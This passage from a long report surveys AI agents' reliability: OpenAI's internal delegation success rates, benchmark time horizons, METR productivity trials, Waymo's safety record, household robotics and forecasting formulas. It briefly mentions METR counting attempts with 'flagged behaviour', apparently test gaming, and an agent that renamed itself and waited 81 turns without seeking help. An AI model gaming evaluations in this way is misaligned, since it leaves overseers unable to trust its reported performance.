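The last column is calculated from the other two. The odds of success doubled about as fast as on OSWorld and GDPval, although the tasks here were real ones, with whatever instructions a busy researcher typed.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. Both are technical work at the same company, so an average success rate for "AI research" is a poor guide to how agents would do at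 any particular job.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' research judgement and the amount of "AI slop", a common term for careless AI output that someone else has to clean up. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than agents at coming up with ideas.

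OpenAI's researchers also rarely asked agents to do high-level planning, the most open-ended part of the job. In September, OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. The amount of text had grown for every type since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. The success rates therefore come mostly from tasks where a person had already decided what was worth doing.

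### When people change what they delegate

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% could partly reflect researchers choosing more suitable tasks. In principle, that change could explain the whole rise. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy three-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and the easy share rises to 72%, the overall rate becomes 46%, even though the agents have not improved.

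An agent's success rate can also stay flat while its ability rises, because people who see it succeed may trust it with harder tasks next time.

There is some evidence for both effects. OpenAI's researchers greatly increased their use of agents for monitoring training runs between January and August, and agents do unusually well at this. But OpenAI also says that delegating higher-level and longer tasks became more common. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that, outside the company, the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

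Grouping tasks by length removes part of the problem, because a shift from one-hour tasks to six-hour tasks doesn't affect the rate for either group, but it doesn't help with changes within a group. To account for those changes, OpenAI could save a sample of the March tasks with all their files and give them to the October agents. This would work like a benchmark made from real requests, though someone would have to guess how a researcher would have answered the agents' questions.

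Better models probably account for a good part of the rise, since agents improved at a similar pace on benchmarks whose tasks stayed the same. But the percentages make the rate of improvement in OpenAI's data look much more certain than it is.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Google published comparable data about its own use of AI in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which it released in autumn 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some components of AI research are becoming automated but people remain involved.

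Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, used both companies' data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He had already expressed scepticism about self-improving AI in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). In his newer essay, he converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into an estimated METR time horizon and compares that with the length of task the company's agents complete in practice. At 80% success, and when the models match, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

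The ratios are larger for the best model available from any company on 1 September. Its estimated horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

A 12-minute horizon may seem odd for agents that finish 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. But 80% is a demanding standard, and success in OpenAI's data falls only slowly as tasks get longer, which means it also rises only slowly as they get shorter. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to the two groups of tasks, and treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints), gives these rough horizons:

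| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, but it is extrapolated from tasks of two to eight hours to much shorter ones. The 50% horizon, which needs less extrapolation, more than doubled, at a rate of one doubling every five months.

The choice of success rate therefore matters a lot. METR's longest 50% horizon for a public model in November was 27 hours, about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. That gap is large, but much smaller than 33-fold, let alone 133-fold. It is probably widening, because benchmark horizons grow 3.9-fold in seven months if they double every 3.6 months, while OpenAI's internal 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. The near-standstill at 80% is much less reliable evidence, since a small error in either group's success rate would change it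 considerably.

### Three objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam's essay addresses is that the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be the best measure. Converting index points to hours magnifies errors, because five points correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon. If the index overrates a model by ten points, the model's estimated horizon is about four times too long.

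METR's direct measurements offer a check on these ratios, because they show 80% horizons between a tenth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of roughly three to seven hours, which is 14 to 34 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The 33-fold ratio is near the top of that range, and the 133-fold ratio is far above it.

The direct measurements also depend on how METR scores attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts with flagged behaviour as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The objection is therefore enough to reject Naam's largest ratios, but a gap of at least tenfold remains at 80% success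 unless the human times behind METR's horizons are also badly wrong. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, too little to close the gap.

A lead at Anthropic over OpenAI and Google couldn't explain the 33-fold ratio, because the ratio compares OpenAI's models with each other. Such a lead could affect only the comparison with the best model from any company. Closing a 33-fold gap would take five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's rate, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models have been within months of each other. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable figures.

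Still, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its agents show the same gap. The closest figure Anthropic has published is the share of its AI research and development work that Claude led, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. That sounds closer to open-ended work than watching a training run, but Anthropic's index relies partly on Claude's own ratings and doesn't give a success rate for each task length.

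The strongest objection is that people sometimes delegate impossible tasks. A researcher may ask an agent to fix an error caused by a broken machine, or to get a gain from an idea that doesn't work. METR's benchmark tasks mostly have known solutions. If 20% or more of the delegated tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon at all. Smaller shares also make a big difference. The table applies the same curve as before to the October results, but only to the tasks that an agent could in principle complete:

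| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |

These shares are only illustrations, but 30% isn't absurd. In METR's original study, skilled people succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks, even though those tasks were possible. If 30% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, its 80% horizon would be two to five times shorter than the benchmark horizon, rather than 10 to 25 times.

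The objection doesn't account for the whole gap, and it can also excuse too much. A good researcher is expected to notice when a request can't work and explain why. An agent that does this in ten minutes has been useful, though the classifier might still count its well-supported "no" as a failure. Spending six hours to produce a plausible false result does harm. For a fair comparison, skilled people would need to attempt a sample of the same requests with the same instructions, so that the agents' failures could be judged against theirs.

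Naam's central point, that agents are much less dependable on delegated work than on benchmark tasks of the same estimated length, holds up against all three objections, at least for OpenAI. The exact ratio is less certain, and a gap of several times at 50% success is easier to defend than one of 33 or 133 times at 80%. At a doubling time of five months, a 12-fold gap is a delay of about a year and a half. That is a serious delay for estimates of when agents could run a long project, but not a reason to expect it to take decades.

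### Whether agents save programmers time

Success rates don't show whether agents help people get more done. An agent may finish half its tasks and still waste time if checking its work takes longer than doing the work by hand. In 2025 METR tested whether AI saves time in a randomised trial of 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used an AI code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

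The programmers had predicted that AI would make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

These programmers were hard to help because they already knew the code well and their projects had strict standards that the AI often didn't meet. An agent may save more time for newcomers, who would otherwise have to read through the code. The result is now mainly evidence about early-2025 models, but the error in the programmers' own estimates still matters because companies often rely on such impressions. In OpenAI's November report, for example, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. This shows how much respondents value the agents, but not how much faster they work with them.

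In METR's follow-up, unlike in its first trial, AI appeared to save programmers time. Returning programmers finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the true speed-up was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part or withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up.

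This controlled trial has the same selection problem as OpenAI's records, because random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that people submit. If they withhold every job for which an agent would save a day, the trial measures the effect only on the remaining tasks. METR also found it hard to measure how long a task took when a programmer ran several agents on different tasks at once. It judged the design unreliable and began to look for alternatives.

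The reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps. People can misjudge how much time a tool saves, as the first trial showed, but by the follow-up some turned down paid work rather than do it without AI. Together, the two trials suggest that agents went from slowing experts down to speeding them up within about a year, though the size of the speedup remains unclear.

### More code and more experiments

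Even when agents save time on each task, people may not finish more work. Most of the data companies have published measures activity rather than finished work. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher's monthly output from Codex and ChatGPT was more than 50 times as large in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, it was about 13 times as large, but these employees probably did not complete 13 times as much legal work.

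The number of experiments is a little closer to a measure of research results than the amount of code. In its September report, OpenAI says that its researchers were contributing code faster and that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would allow more experiments even without agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort.

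The same report gives one sign that agents actually save staff time. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to improve its systems instead. This kind of troubleshooting suits agents because it is usually clear whether an experiment runs.

A large gain in coding speed can lead to a much smaller gain in finished work. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a project's time and agents make that part five times faster. The project then takes 68% as long as before, so a team can complete about 1.5 times as many projects. Even if writing the code took no time, the team could complete only about 1.7 times as many, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. That work includes choosing what to build, reviewing it, settling disagreements and finding out whether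 customers want it.

Much of that remaining work is open-ended. When agents speed up only the checkable part of a job, people can end up with more drafts and experiments waiting for the same few decisions. OpenAI's numbers fit this pattern but don't prove it. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the earlier figure measures how long the agents run, not how much they accomplish.

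Activity can also increase faster than finished work for less discouraging reasons. Developers may spend the effort they save on internal tools and repairs that customers never see, and large projects started with new agents may not be finished yet.

If finished work is only delayed, it should catch up as projects end and firms reorganise their reviews, even if agents don't improve. But if judgement is the bottleneck, faster coding will add less and less until agents can also do some of the choosing and checking. OpenAI's breakdown of agent use could give an early sign of that change, because the share for high-level planning, which was minimal in August, would have to grow.

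## Evidence from robots and self-driving cars

Most of the agents described so far work on computers, where people can usually restore a saved copy after a mistake, but a car crash can't be undone. Self-driving also has an unusually long record. It took decades to go from impressive demonstrations to a service that the public depends on, and robots that handle household objects are further behind. How much this history should lower expectations of capable office agents within a few years depends on why self-driving took so long.

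### From demonstrations to paying passengers

Cars could drive themselves in good conditions long before the public could ride in one without a driver. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a freeway near Munich in 1987. In 2012 a forerunner of Waymo's cars took him onto a California highway and back. Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work, recalled in an October 2025 interview (Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*) that he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 and thought the product was very close.

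Company leaders also expected self-driving cars to arrive soon. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. He later predicted that a software update would "suddenly" enable three million Teslas to drive themselves. But Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla's robotaxi service was still small and restricted to selected customers in June 2025.

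Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. Growth has since slowed in California, the state with the best records. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, up 50% in a year, a rate that doubles rides about every 20 months.

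Waymo is also spreading to new places. In mid-2026, Brooks expected it to grow from five major cities to ten that year. By September it was open in 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimated that it had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area but only dozens in some newer markets (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). The areas with published estimates covered roughly 1,500 square miles, and Waymo added nearly 250 more in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

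### Crashes and calls for help

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. It also calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

Outside researchers reached a similar result on injuries with older data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute that US insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. The rate of these police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there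 were few crashes to count.

Neither study provides much evidence about deaths, because Americans die in crashes at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles would normally include only about three deaths. The cars also keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. The company stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026 after several safety incidents.

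The cars need help much more often than they crash. Brooks describes remote workers who can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers who come to shut a door that a passenger left open. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars about four times per 100 rides. The cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride, counting miles without a passenger, which allows a rough comparison of different failures:

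| Failure | Frequency | Rides without it |
|---|---|---|
| A remote worker has to help | 1 in 25 rides | 96% |
| Any collision, however slight | 1 in 20,000 rides | 99.995% |
| A crash with a serious injury | 1 in 11 million rides | 99.99999% |

The last row is only approximate, because it applies California's miles per ride to all of Waymo's driving and rests on about three crashes, but the difference is very large. Waymo could remove the driver before its cars could finish every trip alone, as long as they were very unlikely to hurt anyone and could stop and get help when they needed it.

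Office agents could enter service the same way, and to some extent they already have, since OpenAI's researchers step in during many successful tasks. But the agent has to detect when it needs help, and the one that renamed itself "Alex Turner" and waited 81 turns for a reply failed to do so.

### A bet from 2010

In 2010 two journalists, Timothy Lee and Ryan Avent, made a bet about self-driving cars. Avent had an infant daughter and thought she would never need to learn to drive, because the cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. Lee doubted that consumers would get them before the 2030s. National Review reported at the time that the stake was $500. The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won.

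Lee had expected lawsuits and cautious regulators to cause much of the delay. He argued that juries would award large sums against carmakers, so companies would not take the risk until the cars were much safer than human drivers. Waymo's safety record fits that prediction, though Karpathy's account suggests that making the technology dependable also caused much of the delay.

Avent was wrong that teenagers would no longer need to learn to drive, but he would have won a bet that someone without a licence could ride alone in a driverless car somewhere in the United States. The wording also matters in a $10,000 bet that codinghorror describes in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*. The optimist wins only if cars that can drive in all conditions, short of a natural disaster or emergency, are on sale or for hire in major US cities by January 2030. Waymo's cars drive alone only in certain places and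 conditions, so the optimist could lose even if Waymo served the ten largest US cities. Forecasts about agents likewise need to state how much help the agents may have.

### Karpathy's nines

Drawing on his five years at Tesla, Karpathy estimated in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to get agents that someone could hire in place of an employee or an intern. He said the agents of the time weren't intelligent enough, used computers badly and couldn't remember what people told them. He described the estimate as an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions about AI.

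Karpathy attributes the slow progress of self-driving to the work needed for each additional "nine" of reliability. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Reaching 99% takes about as much work again, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%, because the remaining problems become rarer and more varied. He thinks his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months.

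Extending the earlier hotel-booking example, with its twenty independent steps, to further nines gives:

| Reliability per step | Success over all twenty steps | Failures per 1,000 assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 878 |
| 99% | 82% | 182 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 20 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 2 |

The second nine turns a nearly useless agent into a fairly good one. The fourth adds less than two percentage points to the success rate, but that matters a great deal if each failure sends a large payment to the wrong account. How soon agents are reliable enough for a task therefore depends on how much harm a failure would do. They could be useful for drafting travel plans years before anyone should let them pay bills.

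Karpathy's rule is also more consistent with METR's chart than it seems. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can do a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. If each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of time, task length therefore grows exponentially. METR's time horizons grow tenfold in about 12 months if they double every 3.6 months, and in about 23 months if they double every seven. The slower rate is well within the range of Tesla's pace.

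### Differences between driving and office work

Driving demands extreme reliability because people are so good at it. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have a crash with a serious injury about once in 580,000 rides as long as Waymo's, but skilled people failed about half of their attempts at METR's longer software tasks. An office agent can be worth using even if it is much less reliable than a self-driving car needs to be, especially if a person or a test checks the result.

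Karpathy thinks people overstate this difference. A mistake in a hobby project is harmless, but a mistake in software that a bank relies on can expose the personal details of millions of people. Agents also write code so quickly that they could do seven years of a person's work, and make the mistakes that go with it, in much less time. These risks are a good reason not to let agents release important software without review. They are a weaker argument about agents' ability, because programmers can test code for a week before release, while a car has to react at once.

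Another difference, Patel said, is that language models already have a good deal of the general understanding that self-driving companies spent much of their time teaching cars. The cars had to learn to recognise what was around them and respond sensibly to something unusual, such as a person waving traffic down the wrong side of the road. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this understanding language models get without extra work, since they still make mistakes and have many gaps.

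He conceded that anything digital is far easier to change and spread than anything physical. Each new robotaxi is an expensive car, and Waymo's cars carried no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove in California in the third quarter of 2026. By contrast, another copy of an agent needs only computing power. The slow spread of robotaxis since 2020 is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a capable agent would spread, though the years before 2020 are relevant to how long it takes to build such an agent.

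### Agents since October 2025

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that he was now programming mostly in English. In a February post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". This reversal concerns programming, but his ten-year estimate was for something closer to a complete employee.

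OpenAI's records of delegated work allow a rough check of the pace. Between March and October 2026, the success rate on two- to four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%. If errors are independent, this means that errors per step fell by 47% in seven months. At that rate, adding a nine of reliability, which requires a 90% fall in errors, would take about 25 months. The same calculation for four- to eight-hour tasks gives 24 months. Both are about the same as Tesla's pace.

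If this continued, agents would finish 90% of the two- to four-hour tasks by about August 2028 and 99% by late 2030. A working year is about 700 times as long as one of those tasks, which requires almost three more nines of reliability, so agents would finish 90% of year-long assignments in about 2034. That is very close to Karpathy's decade. At METR's faster rate of one nine a year, they would get there in 2030.

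The close match is probably partly luck. It depends on only seven months of OpenAI's data, which includes the shifting and impossible tasks already mentioned. Success in that data also falls more slowly with task length than independent errors would imply. But the calculation shows that agents could progress rapidly in 2026 and still be several years from completing long assignments dependably. Karpathy's estimate of a decade looks too long for useful coding agents but still plausible for an agent that can work alone for a year.

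### Robots in ordinary homes

General-purpose robots are at a much earlier stage than self-driving cars. Their developers increasingly use networks that take in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the dishes in the sink", and output movements. Google's RT-1 (2022) succeeded at 97% of the instructions it had practised and 76% of new ones. Its successor, RT-2 (2023), started from a model already trained on text and images from the web. Success in unfamiliar situations rose from 32% to 62%, which is good evidence that general knowledge helps with physical action.

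In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in homes where it had never trained. Wheeled robots running the model could tidy a kitchen or bedroom for 10 to 15 minutes, though they didn't always succeed at first. The developers trained the model on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in around 100 homes, plus data from other kinds of robots and the web. As they included more homes, the model's results in a new home approached those of a model trained in that home.

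Brooks was still unimpressed in mid-2026, writing that nobody had shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between the furniture. He says many demonstration "homes" are film sets with wide, clear floors and no residents. He also knew of no robot that could repeatedly do even one of the main tasks in caring for an elderly person, such as helping them out of bed. Brooks has founded several robot companies, including one that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, so he has a commercial interest but also a lot of relevant experience. His test is harder than Physical Intelligence's because it includes steps, which a robot on wheels can't climb.

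### Why recordings of action are scarce

Robots lag behind chatbots partly because people rarely record the physical details of what they do, such as how hard they grip a wet glass. Developers usually collect training data by having a person steer a robot through a task while the robot records camera images and the position of each joint. Google needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect the 130,000 examples used to train its RT-1 model. By comparison, the text OpenAI used for GPT-3 would take a person about 1,700 years to read, day and night. Recordings from one robot are also only partly useful for another with different arms or hands.

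Cars are an exception to the shortage of recorded data for robots, because millions of people drive every day and a car can record both what is on the road and how the driver moves the wheel and pedals. Self-driving still took many years, so a large supply of recordings probably won't be enough to make household robots dependable.

Simulation lets robots practice without wear or danger. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube with about 13,000 years of simulated experience. No simulation matches a real hand exactly, so OpenAI kept changing the friction, the size of the cube and other details to teach the network to cope with the differences. The real hand solved moderately scrambled cubes 60% of the time and the hardest ones 20% of the time.

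Video is much more plentiful than robot data, but it doesn't include the commands a robot would need to copy the movements it shows. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) partly gets around this. It learned to predict what happens next from over a million hours of video, and used only 62 hours of robot recordings to learn how an arm's movements change the scene. To pick something up, it predicts the results of many possible movements and chooses the one that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. It could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new laboratories 65% to 80% of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but still below 90% reliability on a single short task.

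## Theories of whether agency scales like language

A training program can immediately grade every word a language model predicts, but when an agent runs a shop, it may take months to see whether a decision was good. Researchers have several theories about how much this delay limits agents' progress, and the record since 2020 allows a rough test of each.

### Waiting to learn whether an action was good

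In 2020 there was a good argument that long tasks would be enormously expensive to learn. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI, roughly a model capable enough to make the economy grow ten times as fast. The estimate starts from biological quantities, such as the number of operations a human brain performs per second. Its main formula is:

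*C* = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

*C* is the training compute, and *F* is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* × *P*^*α* is the number of examples the model needs, with *K* around 1,700 and *α* around 0.8. *H* is the effective horizon length, the seconds of experience that pass before the training program receives feedback on whether the model acted well. It differs from METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks a finished model can do.

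Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* contrasts balancing a pole on your hand, where feedback takes less than a second, with running a company, where it takes months or years. By the formula, that difference alone could mean that learning to run a company takes up to 100 million times as much compute.

Cotra's worked example is a model that can master an unfamiliar video game in about an hour, as a person might. Suppose it has 3 billion parameters, which puts it somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, and performs 10¹¹ operations per second. It needs 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 65 billion examples, and each one lasts an hour. The total is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which Cotra priced at $200 million. Applying the formula to the same small model with other delays gives:

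| Wait for feedback | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10²¹ |
| 1 hour | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 27 hours | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 4.7 × 10²⁸ |

Grok 4, a far larger model, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in all. With a hundred times as many parameters, every figure in the table would be about 4,000 times higher, so learning from 27-hour tasks would take about 5,000 times Grok 4's compute. Cotra's median estimates for a transformative model with about as many parameters as the brain has synapses were 10³¹ operations if feedback took about half a minute, 3 × 10³⁴ if it took a working day, and 10³⁸ if it took a year. These estimates assume 2020 training methods.

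Yet by November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues had reported 27-hour horizons for public models. No developer could have given those models billions of day-long practice tasks, each graded only at the end. The formula may still be right about a model that learns a long task only by attempting the whole of it, but learning a long task doesn't always require slow feedback.

Much of AI models' skill at long tasks seems to come from chaining short steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. For frontier models, this task length had doubled only about once a year since 2019. When models can reason in writing and use tools, they complete software tasks that take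 people many hours. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but models clearly gain a great deal from working in steps.

Cotra suggested this in 2020, along with several other ways around slow feedback. People can reward behaviour that usually brings benefits later, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. Some long-range behaviour is simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's Dota system trained with a horizon of only about two minutes, and its excellent fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra expected such shortcuts to need a lot of infrastructure and know-how. She thought they could more plausibly cut the wait for feedback to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, but they worked sooner than that, at least for software.

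The 2020 report also calculates how much these shortcuts matter. It divides skills into timescales, each ten times longer than the last, from one second to about 32 years. If 80% of the training examples can go to the shortest timescale, 80% of the rest to the next, and so on, the average wait for feedback is 15 minutes. If the share is only 20%, the average is 4.4 years. The compute needed for training varies by a factor of about 150,000 depending on how well short skills carry over to long ones, which nobody had measured in 2020.

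Epoch tentatively concluded that a task's horizon length is too hard to measure, and too easy to work around, to be of much use in forecasting. A developer can train mostly on short tasks and only a little on long ones. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a separate error in Cotra's forecast, which assumed slower growth in effective compute than occurred. Both errors made capable agents look further away than they were.

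### A constant chance of failure

A simpler theory looks only at how finished agents perform. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Like a radioactive atom, it then has a half-life *h*, and its chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

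Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This would make sense if long tasks have many steps, any one of which can ruin the result, and agents seldom recover from mistakes.

The half-life is the same thing as the 50% horizon. Taking logarithms gives the length at which success falls to any other level *p*:

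*t*/*h* = ln *p* / ln 0.5

The task length an agent can complete with 80% success should be 0.223/0.693, or 0.32, of its 50% horizon. For 99% success, the ratio is 0.01005/0.693, or about 0.015. An agent with a 12-hour horizon should therefore complete tasks of just under four hours 80% of the time, and ten-minute tasks 99% of the time. These ratios should be the same for every model, however capable.

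METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons, so the prediction is easy to check:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
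| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

The measurements for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and those for Opus 4.6 from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The first four pairs date from before METR expanded its tasks in January 2026, so some differ from its later estimates.

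Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, fits the theory fairly well, but the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is less than a third of the prediction. Part of the discrepancy comes from the measurements. When METR adjusted for errors in the human times, the 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 became 7 h 38 min and 1 h 16 min, a ratio of 0.17. Also leaving out the public tasks and allowing for occasional careless failures on trivial ones raised the ratio to 0.23, still below the 0.32 the theory predicts.

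Ord has since withdrawn the theory. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026), which fits METR's data with a more flexible curve:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*)

Here *s* sets the timescale. If *κ* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *κ* is lower, the rate appears to fall during the task. Hamilton estimates *κ* at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. On tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant rate gives a 6% chance of success, a *κ* of 0.6 gives 20%, and a *κ* of 0.37 gives 31%. Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting their errors, which would partly explain why agents struggle with long tasks.

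But a curve fitted across many tasks can't show what happens within one task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same curve. For example, half of all tasks might be hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. Even if the failure rate were constant within every task, the agent's overall 50% horizon would be about 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. As tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from easy tasks, so the agent seems to become more dependable. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5 solved some tasks near its horizon every time and failed others every time.

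Repeated attempts at the same task provide better evidence. If the failure rate is constant, four attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a four-hour task of the same kind. The task length at which all four attempts succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. An analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites found that this length was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Under Zhao's model, that means the failure rate rises during a task, because shortening a task removes more of the risk when that risk builds up late. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also concludes that the failure rate rises over a run, and finds that performance could collapse within as few as 16 steps that the agent chose for itself.

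Repeated attempts can clearly show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this by asking two open reasoning models for twice as many steps of a simple, checkable task. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the opening steps of the longer version, even though those steps were the same in both versions. So researchers still don't know which happens.

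For forecasting, the size of the gap between horizons at different success rates matters more than its explanation. If agents fail at a constant rate during a task, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by 6.1 doublings, or about 22 months at the pace METR currently measures. The curve METR fitted to Opus 4.6 implies a gap of 11 doublings, or 40 months, and a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. This extrapolates well beyond what the data support, but it shows why a long 50% horizon is a poor guide to when agents will be dependable.

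### Training on tasks with checkable answers

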